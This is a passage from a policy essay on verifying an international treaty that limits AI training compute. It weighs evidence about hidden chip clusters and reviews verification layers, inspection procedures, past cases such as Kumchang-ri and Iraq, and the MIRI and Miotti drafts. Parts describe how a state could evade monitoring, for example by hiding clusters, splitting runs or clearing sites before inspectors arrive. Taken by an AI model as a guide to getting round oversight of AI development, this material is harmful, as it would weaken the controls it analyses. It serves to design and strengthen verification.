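Now suppose the analyst also has payment records, which flag 60 percent of real clusters and 1 percent of innocent sites, and whose errors are independent of the sensor's. There is a 54 percent chance that both sources will flag the guilty site, and they will both flag an average of 0.5 innocent sites. A site that both flag therefore has about a 52 percent chance of being guilty.

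The same calculation is quicker with odds. Each source multiplies the odds of guilt by the rate at which it flags guilty sites divided by the rate at which it flags innocent ones:

new odds = old odds × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.60 / 0.01) = (1 / 999) × 18 × 60 = 1.08

Another independent source as accurate as the sensor would raise the probability to 95 percent. If the payment records showed nothing unusual, the probability for a site flagged by the sensor would instead fall from 1.8 to 0.7 percent.

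Requiring both sources to flag a site will miss the hidden cluster 46 percent of the time. Narrowing the list of candidate sites makes the flags stronger evidence without causing more misses. If chip records reduced the list to 100 sites, a site flagged by both sources would have a 92 percent probability of being the hidden cluster.

The example also assumes that a hidden cluster exists. If there is only a one in ten chance that it does, the 52 percent probability falls to about 10 percent. Nobody knows how many governments would cheat, so analysts may start with different estimates of that chance and disagree about a site even if they interpret every image the same way.

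### When two sources share an error

The 52 percent figure relies on the strong assumption that errors in the sensor and the payment records are unrelated. A cryptocurrency mine runs hot and buys a lot of electrical equipment, so the sensor and the records could both wrongly flag it. The records wrongly flag about ten sites in total. The next table shows what happens as the sensor also wrongly flags more of those ten, while each source's error rate stays the same.

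| Share of the records' false alarms that also fool the sensor | Innocent sites both sources flag | Probability that a site both flag is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (unrelated errors) | 0.5 | 52 percent |
| 10 percent | 1 | 35 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 | 10 percent |
| 100 percent | 10 | 5 percent |

The problem is worse if one source repeats the other. If a bank flags a company because the government has asked about it, the bank's report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 1.8 percent. An analyst therefore needs to know how often each source is right, what could have misled it, and where it got its information.

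### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND and colleagues, proposes six layers of verification that could back each other up.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved software and record what they do | Versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
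| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides copy the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Meters track power use, and inspectors rerun some declared work | Methods incomplete; may need millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected channels | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
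| National intelligence | States use agents, intercepts and hacking | Already in use for other purposes |

Each layer is supposed to confirm four things: that operators ran the jobs they declared, that those jobs obeyed the rules, that declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters are hidden. A cheater will target the weakest of these checks, so even excellent monitoring of declared sites helps little if hidden ones are easy to build.

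Hidden clusters are hard for the technical layers to detect, because nobody can attach a meter to a building they haven't found. Those layers would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory, or on servers that stop working without a valid license. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers because a state can evade satellite detection. But evasion may expose the state in other ways. For example, few companies know how to build an underwater data center, and their staff might reveal the project.

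Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. That seems fair between the technical layers and the three that depend on people, but less so among the layers within each group. Taps and outside sensors would both send their data to small computing clusters that the two sides trust, so a flaw in those clusters could corrupt the data from both. A small, loyal and closely watched crew would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, but a hidden project might need far fewer, especially if AI systems did much of the engineering.

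The layers are also meant for jobs that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for 60 days could do about ten times as much computing as a run at the treaty's ceiling. A run just above the ceiling could therefore go unnoticed within a margin of error that would be acceptable for the larger job.

Adding layers doesn't automatically reduce false alarms. Suppose each of six fully independent layers flags 60 percent of hidden clusters and 5 percent of innocent sites. These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. The number of hidden clusters caught and innocent sites wrongly suspected depends on how many layers must agree before anyone acts.

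| Layers that must agree | Chance of catching the hidden cluster | Innocent sites flagged out of 999 | Probability that a flagged site is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.6 percent | 265 | 0.4 percent |
| At least 2 | 96 percent | 33 | 3 percent |
| At least 3 | 82 percent | 2 | 27 percent |

A sensible system would use a single flag to decide where to look next and would require agreement before making an accusation.

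### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 the press reported that American intelligence had found a large underground construction site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea and suspected it was a secret nuclear plant. Other signs soon seemed to support this suspicion. FAS's *Kumchangni* cites South Korean reports of high-voltage wire around an artificial lake, a large military guard and an excavation of 400,000 cubic meters, big enough for a 200-megawatt reactor. In October a South Korean opposition lawmaker claimed that the wiring, a dam and the presence of elite engineers proved the site was nuclear.

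All these signs fit a reactor, but most would also fit an ordinary military site. C. Kenneth Quinones, a former North Korea desk officer at the State Department, argued at the time in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that North Korea relies heavily on underground facilities for many purposes and that the United States should inspect the site before drawing conclusions. In the worked example's terms, tunneling would flag so many innocent North Korean sites that it barely changed the odds of a reactor. Another copy of his essay, *Kumjangni Fact or Fiction 1998*, notes that nobody outside the three governments involved had seen credible evidence of a new nuclear facility.

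NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korea first said the site stored food and demanded $300 million for access. The two sides reached an agreement in March 1999. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang* reports that North Korea dropped the demand and received help with growing potatoes. The United States also gave large amounts of food, which it described as purely humanitarian.

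Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site that May. They chose their own route and measured and filmed every underground area of the main complex. Their official report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), describes mostly bare rock and no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment. The tunnels were the wrong size and shape for a plutonium reactor and poorly suited to extracting plutonium from used fuel. The U.S. Department of State's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second team found nothing changed a year later.

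Some skeptics thought North Korea might have already removed equipment, because satellites had shown more vehicles and people at the site before the visit. The State Department replied that construction hadn't reached the stage where nuclear equipment would be present, which was persuasive because the site was bare rock. A data center would be harder to judge, since a crew could remove the servers in a few days and leave inspectors with only the power cables and cooling pipes to examine.

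The visit also settled only a narrow question, since the American report acknowledged that the tunnels could hold a nuclear facility after substantial modification. In February 2026, *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites* (Albright and Faragasso, 2026) listed Kumchang-ni, another spelling of the name, as one of two probable outdoor sites for testing nuclear-weapon explosives. The shared name doesn't show that the test site and the tunnels are connected.

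The evidence in 1998 was strong enough to justify requesting a visit but not claiming a violation. The request succeeded, but the inspection took place about nine months after the first press reports. In that time, 10,000 H100s could have crossed the treaty's ceiling more than 200 times.

### The assessments of Iraq in 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion in March 2003, a large American-led search found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear program. As at Kumchang-ri, several kinds of evidence had seemed to support the same conclusion.

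Much of that agreement was an illusion. American military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports that all came from one defector, Curveball, who made up the story of the mobile biological laboratories. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the CIA could not question him itself until 2004. Analysts also believed that activity at suspected chemical sites was increasing. A presidential commission later found that they may have seen more trucks partly because satellites were photographing the sites more often.

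Other evidence had a plausible innocent explanation. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and IAEA inspectors reached a similar conclusion. The October estimate recorded the disagreement, but senior officials often spoke in public as though there were almost none. A Senate committee later criticized analysts for "layering", which meant building new judgments on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. If an analyst is 70 percent sure of each of three independent claims, a conclusion that depends on all three has a probability of only 34 percent.

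Missing records caused a similar mistake. Iraq could not show what had happened to all the chemical agents it once had, and some governments assumed that it had hidden the rest. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, told the Security Council in February 2003 that a gap of about 1,000 tonnes did not prove that the agent still existed. Chip registers will have similar gaps, which justify a search but are not evidence that any particular building is being used for prohibited computing.

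The inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, made hundreds of visits and found no revived weapons program. Those results should have changed analysts' minds. Suppose an analyst was 90 percent sure of a hidden program, and a round of inspections had a 70 percent chance of finding one if it existed. Finding nothing in the first round should have lowered the analyst's confidence to 73 percent, and finding nothing in an independent second round should have lowered it to 45 percent. Analysts who treat every empty site as proof of good concealment cannot learn from inspections that they are wrong.

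Past mistakes help explain the suspicion of Iraq in 2002. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that international inspections had largely missed the country's real nuclear program before 1991. Having underestimated Iraq once, governments had some reason to start with a high probability that the suspicion was right, but less reason to keep it that high as the evidence weakened.

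### How to use intelligence without exposing its source

A treaty body will depend on information from governments. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. They think states would resist giving an international agency its own spies, since it could then spy on them. States with weak intelligence services might instead rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

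Many intelligence-sharing agreements between governments contain a third-party rule, which forbids the recipient to pass information on without the consent of the agency that supplied it. The rule protects sources but can prevent others from checking a claim. In early 2003 the IAEA received documents that supposedly showed Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. It soon established that they were forgeries, which it could not have done from a summary.

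The IAEA's November 2011 report on Iran shows how the agency weighs outside information. The agency had more than 1,000 pages of documents alleging past work on nuclear weapons, and more than ten states had contributed further information. It compared this material with what it had learned through its own work and from Iran, and judged the information credible overall because the technical details, people, organizations and dates were consistent. Consistency is useful evidence, but a careful forger would also make documents consistent, so the information Iran itself had supplied was especially valuable. Iran complained that it could not answer documents it had not seen, and some of the states that supplied them had refused to let the agency hand over copies.

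A compute treaty could handle this with two versions of each report. A short version for the accused state would give the location, the suspected activity and the facts it needs to respond. The full version would go to a few vetted staff of the treaty body, who could examine the originals in a secure room but not keep copies. They would also ask each government whether its information came from an image, an intercept or a person, and who else had received it. If Japan and Britain both reported the same site, the staff could then tell whether both governments were relying on the same defector.

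The MIRI draft would rule this out by providing for unfiltered sharing with the United States and China. Some governments would probably then stop sharing their best evidence.

### Accusations made for other reasons

Governments and companies may also have ulterior motives for reporting a site. A state might want to see inside a rival's most advanced data center, and a company might want inspectors to disrupt a competitor. Quinones attributed the press stories about Kumchang-ri to deliberate leaks by intelligence officials who wanted to change American policy toward North Korea. The allegations led Congress to threaten to stop funding a nuclear agreement with the country. Even so, some of the officials who suspected the site may have been sincere.

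Because the treaty body can't reliably judge a state's motives, it could require each state to attach a probability to every report, and later publish how often that state's reports proved correct. If only one in twenty of the sites a state rated at 50 percent turned out to violate the treaty, others would know to discount its claims. A poor record should not bar a state from reporting, because even a state that often makes false accusations will sometimes be right.

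A government may also prefer, for political reasons, to overlook a violation by an ally or a major trading partner. Analysts should therefore record how likely they think a violation is before political officials decide what to do, so that the treaty body or a later inquiry can see whether anyone held back a report.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Scher and colleagues would allow inspections of suspected sites on "credible information", but Article X does not say what makes information credible. It allows the treaty's governing council to seek more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Baker and colleagues describe a longer series of steps for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to closer investigation, more intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties.

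The right threshold for each step depends on the cost of being wrong. A response is worthwhile if the probability of guilt exceeds:

cost of troubling an innocent site / (cost of troubling an innocent site + cost of leaving a guilty one alone)

If a pointless question does a fiftieth as much harm as ignoring a hidden cluster, a state should ask once the probability that a cluster exists passes 2 percent. If a pointless inspection does a third as much harm, the threshold is 25 percent. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but writing down rough thresholds in advance makes it harder to set different ones for friends and enemies. For suspected sites abroad, a state could use the following scale.

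| Response | Rough probability of guilt | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | Below 2 percent | One anomaly from one method, such as a hot building |
| Ask the host state | 2 to 10 percent | An anomaly that a second look has not explained |
| Report to the treaty body | 10 to 25 percent | Two kinds of evidence that probably don't share an error, or an insider's account with details others can check |
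| Report and request an inspection | Above 25 percent | Strong independent evidence that points to a specific building and to something inspectors could find there |

A threshold of 10 percent means many reports will concern sites with no prohibited computing. This is acceptable if a report starts a confidential inquiry rather than making a public accusation. The threshold also gives "credible information" in a reporting duty a practical meaning. Sanctions, force or a public claim of a violation need much stronger evidence, which will usually require an inspection.

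How fast a state acts should depend on more than the probability of a violation. Questioning a guilty operator warns them, and they may move the chips, so a state that suspects a large cluster should go straight to the treaty body. At a declared site, the authorities can also order a temporary shutdown while they check. Current contracts imply a rental price of about $2.50 an hour per H100, so idling 10,000 of them for a day costs around $600,000, a small loss compared with the harm of missing a prohibited run. Within its own territory, a state seldom needs the scale because it can send an inspector.

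National authorities also have to filter what they pass on. Wasil and colleagues cite the suspicious activity reports that American banks must file, one of which helped expose a bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. But American financial firms file more than four million of them a year, and a treaty body with a few hundred staff could not read that many. Companies should therefore send their tips to a national office that combines them and forwards only the cases that reach the reporting threshold.

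Each open case should have a review date, when an analyst who did not work on it decides whether the evidence still supports the suspicion.

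## Clarification requests and on-site inspections

Arms control treaties usually offer two ways to check a report of a suspected violation. Governments can ask the accused state for an explanation, or inspectors can visit the suspected site at short notice (a challenge inspection). The MIRI draft includes both and takes much of its procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997.

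### From a question to a visit under the MIRI draft

Under Article XI of the draft, a state with a concern about another state notifies that state, the head of the treaty body and the executive council. The suspected state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the state that raised the concern can ask the council for help, including a challenge inspection.

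Under Article X, any party can also request an inspection without first asking for clarification, and the council can propose one based on the treaty body's analysis. Either way, the council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, must approve the inspection by consensus. The state where the site is located then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

During those 24 hours other parties may watch the site, and their officials may inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The draft doesn't explain how the officials would get there in time. A declared site might already have resident inspectors, but embassy staff would probably be the first to arrive at an undeclared one.

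The inspectors must be acceptable to both the state that asked for the visit and the state that receives it. The treaty body helps maintain lists of approved inspectors, but the draft doesn't say whether a state can still reject names once the council has called an inspection. If so, a state could spend the 24 hours arguing about the team. Allowing objections only when the lists are drawn up would prevent this.

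One state can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council can change this limit by consensus. The limit could protect an operator who splits a run across many sites. Inspectors would reach it before they had seen all 34 small sites in the network Rahman simulated, unless the council counted simultaneous visits as a single inspection.

The draft also sets no deadline for the council's own decision. Scher and colleagues say they chose short deadlines in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting on their own, and they think even 5 days may be too long. If the council took two weeks to decide, the other short deadlines would no longer serve that purpose.

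### How the Chemical Weapons Convention arranges an inspection

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state 10 days to answer a request for clarification. If the answer is inadequate, the requesting state can ask again, and the council can have a group of experts examine the available information. After 60 days without a resolution, the requesting state can seek a special session of all the parties. Any party can also request a challenge inspection at any place under another party's control. It should try to clarify the matter first whenever possible, but it is not required to.

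The inspection then goes ahead unless three-quarters of all council members vote within 12 hours to stop it, on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, compared with one under the MIRI draft. To discourage abuse, the council later reviews whether the request was justified and can consider making the requesting state bear some of the cost.

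The convention's detailed rules, in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, set the following timetable.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The inspected state learns the location of the site | At least 12 hours before the team's planned arrival in the country |
| The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival |
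| The team reaches the edge of the site | 36 hours after arrival, or 24 hours for a declared facility |
| The team gets inside | 108 hours after arrival |
| The inspection ends | After at most 84 hours, unless the inspected state agrees to more |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to its office |

The wait before entry is long mainly because the two sides may disagree about the site's boundary. They can negotiate at the site for up to 72 hours, and if they fail to agree, the boundary proposed by the inspected state applies. The head of the treaty's secretariat chooses the inspection team, which can't include nationals of the requesting or inspected state. The requesting state may send an observer if the inspected state agrees, and the final report must record any refusal.

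### How states have used these procedures

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers the Chemical Weapons Convention. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the convention, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The OPCW has instead carried out missions in Syria, Ukraine, Germany, the United Kingdom and elsewhere under ad hoc arrangements.

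Missing practical arrangements could also delay an inspection by days. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 parties had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 20 had provided no usable information on visas. Only 94 had supplied flight clearances for unscheduled aircraft or explained how to get them quickly. A compute treaty should probably require each state to make such arrangements before it joins.

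States have used the clarification procedure more often. On March 5, 2026, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia a formal request through the council. They accuse Russia of poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024. Russia replied on March 13, within the time limit, but France raised the matter with the council again on May 4, as the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. Germany (2026) told the council that Russia had blamed Western secret services, and called this "obvious nonsense".

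The European Union (2026) likewise complained that Russia had given no plausible explanation, under the same article, for its alleged use of chemical agents in Ukraine. A state can therefore answer by the deadline without resolving the dispute. In February, the research institute FDD (2026), which wants tougher action against Russia, noted that states had asked for clarification but had not started a formal OPCW investigation.

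An accused state can use the procedure too. After German doctors treated Navalny for an earlier poisoning in 2020, Russia invoked the 10-day rule to demand his test results and biological samples from Germany, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*. A state suspected of hiding a data center could demand the satellite images and intercepted messages behind the accusation. If a compute treaty lets states withhold their sources when they report a site, it should also let them do so when they answer such a request.

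### Inspection time and training time

If a state asks for clarification first, the MIRI draft allows 5 days for the answer and 1 day for access, 6 days in total. About 1,950 H100s can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time. The next table makes the same comparison for the other routes, counting from when the suspected state is first notified. It assumes 12 hours' notice under the Chemical Weapons Convention and leaves out the time the MIRI draft's council takes to decide.

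| Procedure | Time until inspectors enter | H100s that can finish a 10^24 run by then |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, inspection only | 1 day | 11,700 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, most declared facilities | 39 hours | 7,200 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, other sites | 5 days | 2,340 |
| MIRI draft, clarification first | 6 days | 1,950 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, clarification first | 15 days | 780 |

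If the council in the MIRI draft took a week to decide after an unsatisfactory answer, the 6 days would become 13, and 900 H100s would be enough.

If the treaty set a much higher ceiling and banned only runs as large as the largest current ones, a state could wait until it learned of a run before acting and still have time to stop it. Those runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 100,000 H100s about 58 days, so inspectors who arrived on the sixth day would find the run only a tenth complete.

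With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors who wait for evidence of a run will usually arrive after it has finished. The duty to report therefore has to begin with the cluster, preferably while someone is still buying or installing the chips. About three months pass between the sale of a chip and its use, which would be enough time for even a slow inspection procedure.

The treaty could also require the operator to switch off the suspected chips as soon as the council calls an inspection. Article X of the MIRI draft has no such rule. Other states could partly check compliance from outside, since switching off 10,000 H100s would cut a site's power draw by about 12 megawatts. If inspectors found no violation, the treaty body could compensate the owner for the lost day of computing.

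### What inspectors would look for

Inspectors at an undeclared site first have to establish whether it contains a covered cluster. They would find the AI servers, identify the chips, add up their computing capacity and memory, and compare the serial numbers with the treaty body's register. They wouldn't have to show what the chips had been doing.

Violations are harder to detect at a declared site because having the chips there is legal. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect an unauthorized training run. Until such chips are common, inspectors would have to rely on the operator's job records, saved copies of unfinished models, electricity readings and interviews with staff. Wasil and colleagues also propose visits to the developer's offices, where inspectors would question employees, audit documents and training records, and perhaps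 review code.

Inspectors can guard the hardware more easily than the model it produced. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 H100s in their servers weigh more than 160 tonnes and would fill at least eight large trucks. But a model with 72 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up only 144 gigabytes. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in about two minutes. Inspectors should therefore begin monitoring the site's network connections at the same time as its gates.

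The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors check vehicles leaving a site, but exempts people on foot and personal passenger cars. That would be a serious gap in a compute treaty, because an ordinary car could carry enough loose chips for a covered cluster. The MIRI draft allows officials to inspect everyone who leaves, which is more intrusive but better suited to finding chips.

### Checking a military site without learning its secrets

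A military data center may hold weapon designs or intelligence files, so its owner has a legitimate reason to limit what foreign inspectors can see. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, in which the inspected state and the inspectors negotiate how much of each place the inspectors may see. The state can remove papers, cover sensitive equipment, log off computers, or limit inspectors to a certain number of rooms that they pick at random. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site.

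A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that what it is hiding does not violate the treaty. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. It can't invoke national security to conceal a violation.

These rules would need changes for a compute treaty because inspectors would be there to examine the computers. At a chemical site, inspectors can usually do their job with the computers covered and switched off. Under a compute treaty, a state could still cover screens, labels and other equipment, but inspectors would have to examine the servers closely enough to tell whether they contained AI chips.

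Inspectors could open fewer servers by choosing racks at random. Suppose a military data center has 300 racks and 31 of them hold 1,000 hidden H100s. If inspectors open 20 random racks, they have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that holds H100s. If the site hides only 24 H100s in a single rack, the chance falls to 7 percent. Sampling works well against a large cluster, but enforcing the 16-chip limit would mean checking nearly every rack.

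Power readings could help inspectors choose which racks to open. A rack of 32 H100s draws almost 40 kilowatts at full load, several times as much as most racks of ordinary servers, and a meter on the supply cable can measure this without access to data. The operator could hide the chips from the meter by switching them off, so inspectors would still have to open some racks that draw little power.

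To identify chips without exposing files, inspectors could use a reader that shows only the type of chip and whether the treaty body has registered it. The host would worry that the reader copied data, and the inspectors would worry that the host had tampered with the device. To address both concerns, the inspectors could bring several identical readers, let the host choose one to take apart before the visit, and keep the others under guard.

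The MIRI draft provides for less physical access at military and intelligence sites than elsewhere, which Scher and colleagues concede other parties may regard as unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would also have a reason to put its cluster at one of these sites.

### What an empty building proves

If inspectors find an empty hall, the owner may have planned a data center and run out of money, or may have removed the chips the night before the inspection. How reassuring the empty hall is depends mainly on whether the owner could have cleared it unseen.

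Suppose governments think there is a 50 percent chance that a building holds a hidden cluster. If nobody watched the exits and a guilty owner had a 60 percent chance of clearing the building before inspectors arrived, finding it empty should lower their estimate only to about 38 percent. If observers watched the exits from the start and a guilty owner had a 10 percent chance of clearing it unseen, the estimate should fall to about 9 percent. Spending six days on questions before posting observers can therefore make an inspection much less informative, because it gives the owner time to remove the cluster.

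Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here because nuclear material leaves traces. In 2003 Iran renovated the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran before letting the IAEA take samples, which still contained particles of enriched uranium. In June 2008 inspectors found uranium particles at al-Kibar in Syria, even though the government had cleared away the bombed reactor and put up another building.

AI chips leave no such dust, but electricity meter readings may provide similar evidence. If a supposedly unfinished building used 340 megawatt-hours last month, enough for a prohibited run, its owner would need to explain why. Inspectors should get the readings from both the power company and the site's operator, since either could alter its copy. Delivery records and interviews with former maintenance workers could also show what the building once held. This evidence would not show where the chips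 went, so the treaty body should keep counting them as missing.

### The IAEA's special inspections

The IAEA designed its ordinary inspections mainly to check nuclear material that states had declared. If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, including at an undeclared site. The two best-known cases had opposite results.

In 1992 Romania's new government asked the IAEA for a special inspection of its own country. The agency found that a research institute had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The IAEA's board reported the matter to the UN Security Council for information only, because Romania had disclosed it voluntarily.

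In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites at Yongbyon in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. Samples had already contradicted North Korea's declaration about its plutonium, and the waste could have shown how much the country had separated. North Korea said the sites were military and refused, and the agency never carried out the inspection. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on April 1 the IAEA's board found it in noncompliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

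The Romanian case resembles what has happened in Syria since the fall of the Assad government in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons. A UN official told the Security Council in January 2026 that information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The new government says it has given inspectors unrestricted access. In both countries, inspectors learned most when the people in charge no longer had anything to hide, so these cases offer little reassurance about inspections of a government that is still hiding something.

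The IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, after the failures in Iraq and North Korea. States that accept it declare much more about their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. They also let inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at 2 hours' notice for a building on a site where inspectors are already working. Inspectors can take environmental samples and, as Scher and colleagues note, interview operators.

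Inspection visits under the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol are common enough that a request for one is not a public accusation. A compute treaty could achieve the same effect by having inspectors make some random visits to data centers every year. But the protocol is voluntary, and a state that accepts it can later stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but North Korea has never had one.

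### The argument over the council's veto

Under consensus approval, the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own territory. They hold most of the world's AI chips, so a hidden cluster would matter most in those two countries. Each could also block an inspection of an ally, and a state such as Japan would have no other way to obtain an inspection under the treaty.

The North Korean case shows how much the voting rule can matter. The IAEA's board found North Korea in noncompliance by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya voting against. Under a consensus rule, China alone could have prevented the finding.

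The best argument for consensus is that the two powers probably wouldn't join without it. Up to 20 surprise visits a year to a rival's most advanced data centers would be a major opportunity for espionage. Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is weaker than it looks, because the 1998 US law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

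The convention's record also suggests that an easy voting rule doesn't lead states to request inspections. A government that requests one must reveal some of its evidence and risks similar requests in return. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim the inspection cleared it. These drawbacks would remain even if the MIRI draft dropped the veto.

Supporters can add that a veto would not cut the other power off from information. Under the draft, the United States and China each run their own verification effort and receive all the treaty body's information. If China blocked a visit to a building that American satellites had flagged, American officials would presumably become more suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly notes that a refusal to cooperate could count both as a sign of a violation and as a procedural breach in itself.

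However, that second point holds only if cooperation is a duty. The MIRI draft gives each council member the right to withhold consent, so a veto does not violate the treaty. By contrast, a state that refuses an approved inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention violates that treaty, even if the site contains nothing prohibited. A determined government can keep inspectors out under either rule, so the strongest reason to give up consensus is that refusal would then be a violation.

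The convention's rule wouldn't work unchanged with a council of two. If the United States asked to inspect a site in China and neither could vote, nobody would be left to decide. The council would need more members, or some inspections would have to go ahead automatically. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, takes the first approach. An inspection needs approval from 30 of its 51 council members, who have 96 hours to decide.

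The New START treaty of 2010 let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's declared bases, without a vote on individual visits. A compute treaty could similarly let the United States and China each demand, for example, five inspections a year in the other's territory, including at undeclared sites. A small quota would limit espionage and make each side save its requests for its strongest suspicions. For inspections in other countries, the council could still object, but only within 12 hours, so that a slow decision would no longer give the operator time to finish a prohibited run.

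## When a state fails to report or to stop an operation

When inspectors confirm that a prohibited run took place, the state where it happened has usually failed in one of four ways: it did not look for the operation, looked but missed it, knew about it but did not report it, or reported it but did not act to stop it. The treaty body has to find out which failure occurred, because a government with too few inspectors needs help, while one that protected the operator may do so again.

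### Telling the failures apart

| Failure | Evidence | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Did not look | No search plan, budget or visit records | A deadline, technical help and outside inspectors, then a stop on chip deliveries |
| Looked and missed | Dated records of a search that covered this kind of site | A better search method, with penalties for the operator only |
| Knew and stayed silent | A tip, permit or message that reached an official before the discovery | Full disclosure, surrender of the chips, sanctions |
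| Reported and did not act | Power readings that stay high after the report | Help if the state can't act, sanctions if it won't |

A government that knew about a prohibited site will probably claim that it searched for such sites and missed this one. The treaty body can test that claim only if the search left records, so it should collect visit logs every year, before anyone has a reason to alter them. The pattern of visits can also suggest that the authority avoided certain sites on purpose. If an authority visits 90 percent of candidate sites and says it skipped the rest at random, the chance that it would skip all three sites of one particular company is about 1 in 1,000.

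Scher and colleagues recognize that a state may overlook a cluster or conceal it, but the remedies in the MIRI draft are the same in either case.

After militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice did not treat the initial attack as Iran's own act, but it held Iran responsible for not stopping it. The Iranian authorities knew their duty, knew the embassy needed help, had the means to help and did nothing. The Court also held that the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it. By the same reasoning, if a government let a company finish a prohibited run and then took the model for its own use, the run would become an act of the state.

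Some states will report a run but be unable to stop it. One reader asked MIRI what would prevent a Latin American drug cartel from building superintelligence with chips that nobody could legally use anymore. A member of the MIRI team called the problem non-trivial, but replied that chips would still have a legal market, governments would crack down on smuggling, and few people have the necessary skills. If a cartel got the chips anyway, foreign police or technicians might help the host state more than a penalty would.

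Article IV of Miotti's draft requires each state party to prepare an emergency plan for halting a training run and to test it regularly. Testing would expose weaknesses in the plan before it was needed, and a state that had passed a test could not easily claim later that it lacked the means to halt a run.

### What each draft allows

Miotti's draft contains no penalties for states. Article XII requires states that disagree about the treaty to consult each other and settle the dispute by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice, such as mediation or arbitration, but it sets no deadline. Only the UN Security Council, which receives the reports that Article II(5) requires, could impose compulsory measures. The Council can order sanctions or authorize force if at least nine of its 15 members vote in favor and none of China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States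 vetoes the decision.

The MIRI draft goes much further. If its executive council finds a violation, the council can require more monitoring, restrict the state's AI activities, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

A state party may also take Protective Actions without the council's recommendation. It needs credible evidence that someone, inside or outside the treaty, is working toward superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits or is about to start. Except in emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state may not use it to take territory or change a government. The state must also publish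 a statement naming the action's targets and the conditions for stopping. The council reviews the action afterwards.

The draft treats any unauthorized run above the ceiling, even one of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, as an attempt to build superintelligence. Only the tests of necessity and proportionality would rule out an airstrike in response.

### The dispute over Protective Actions

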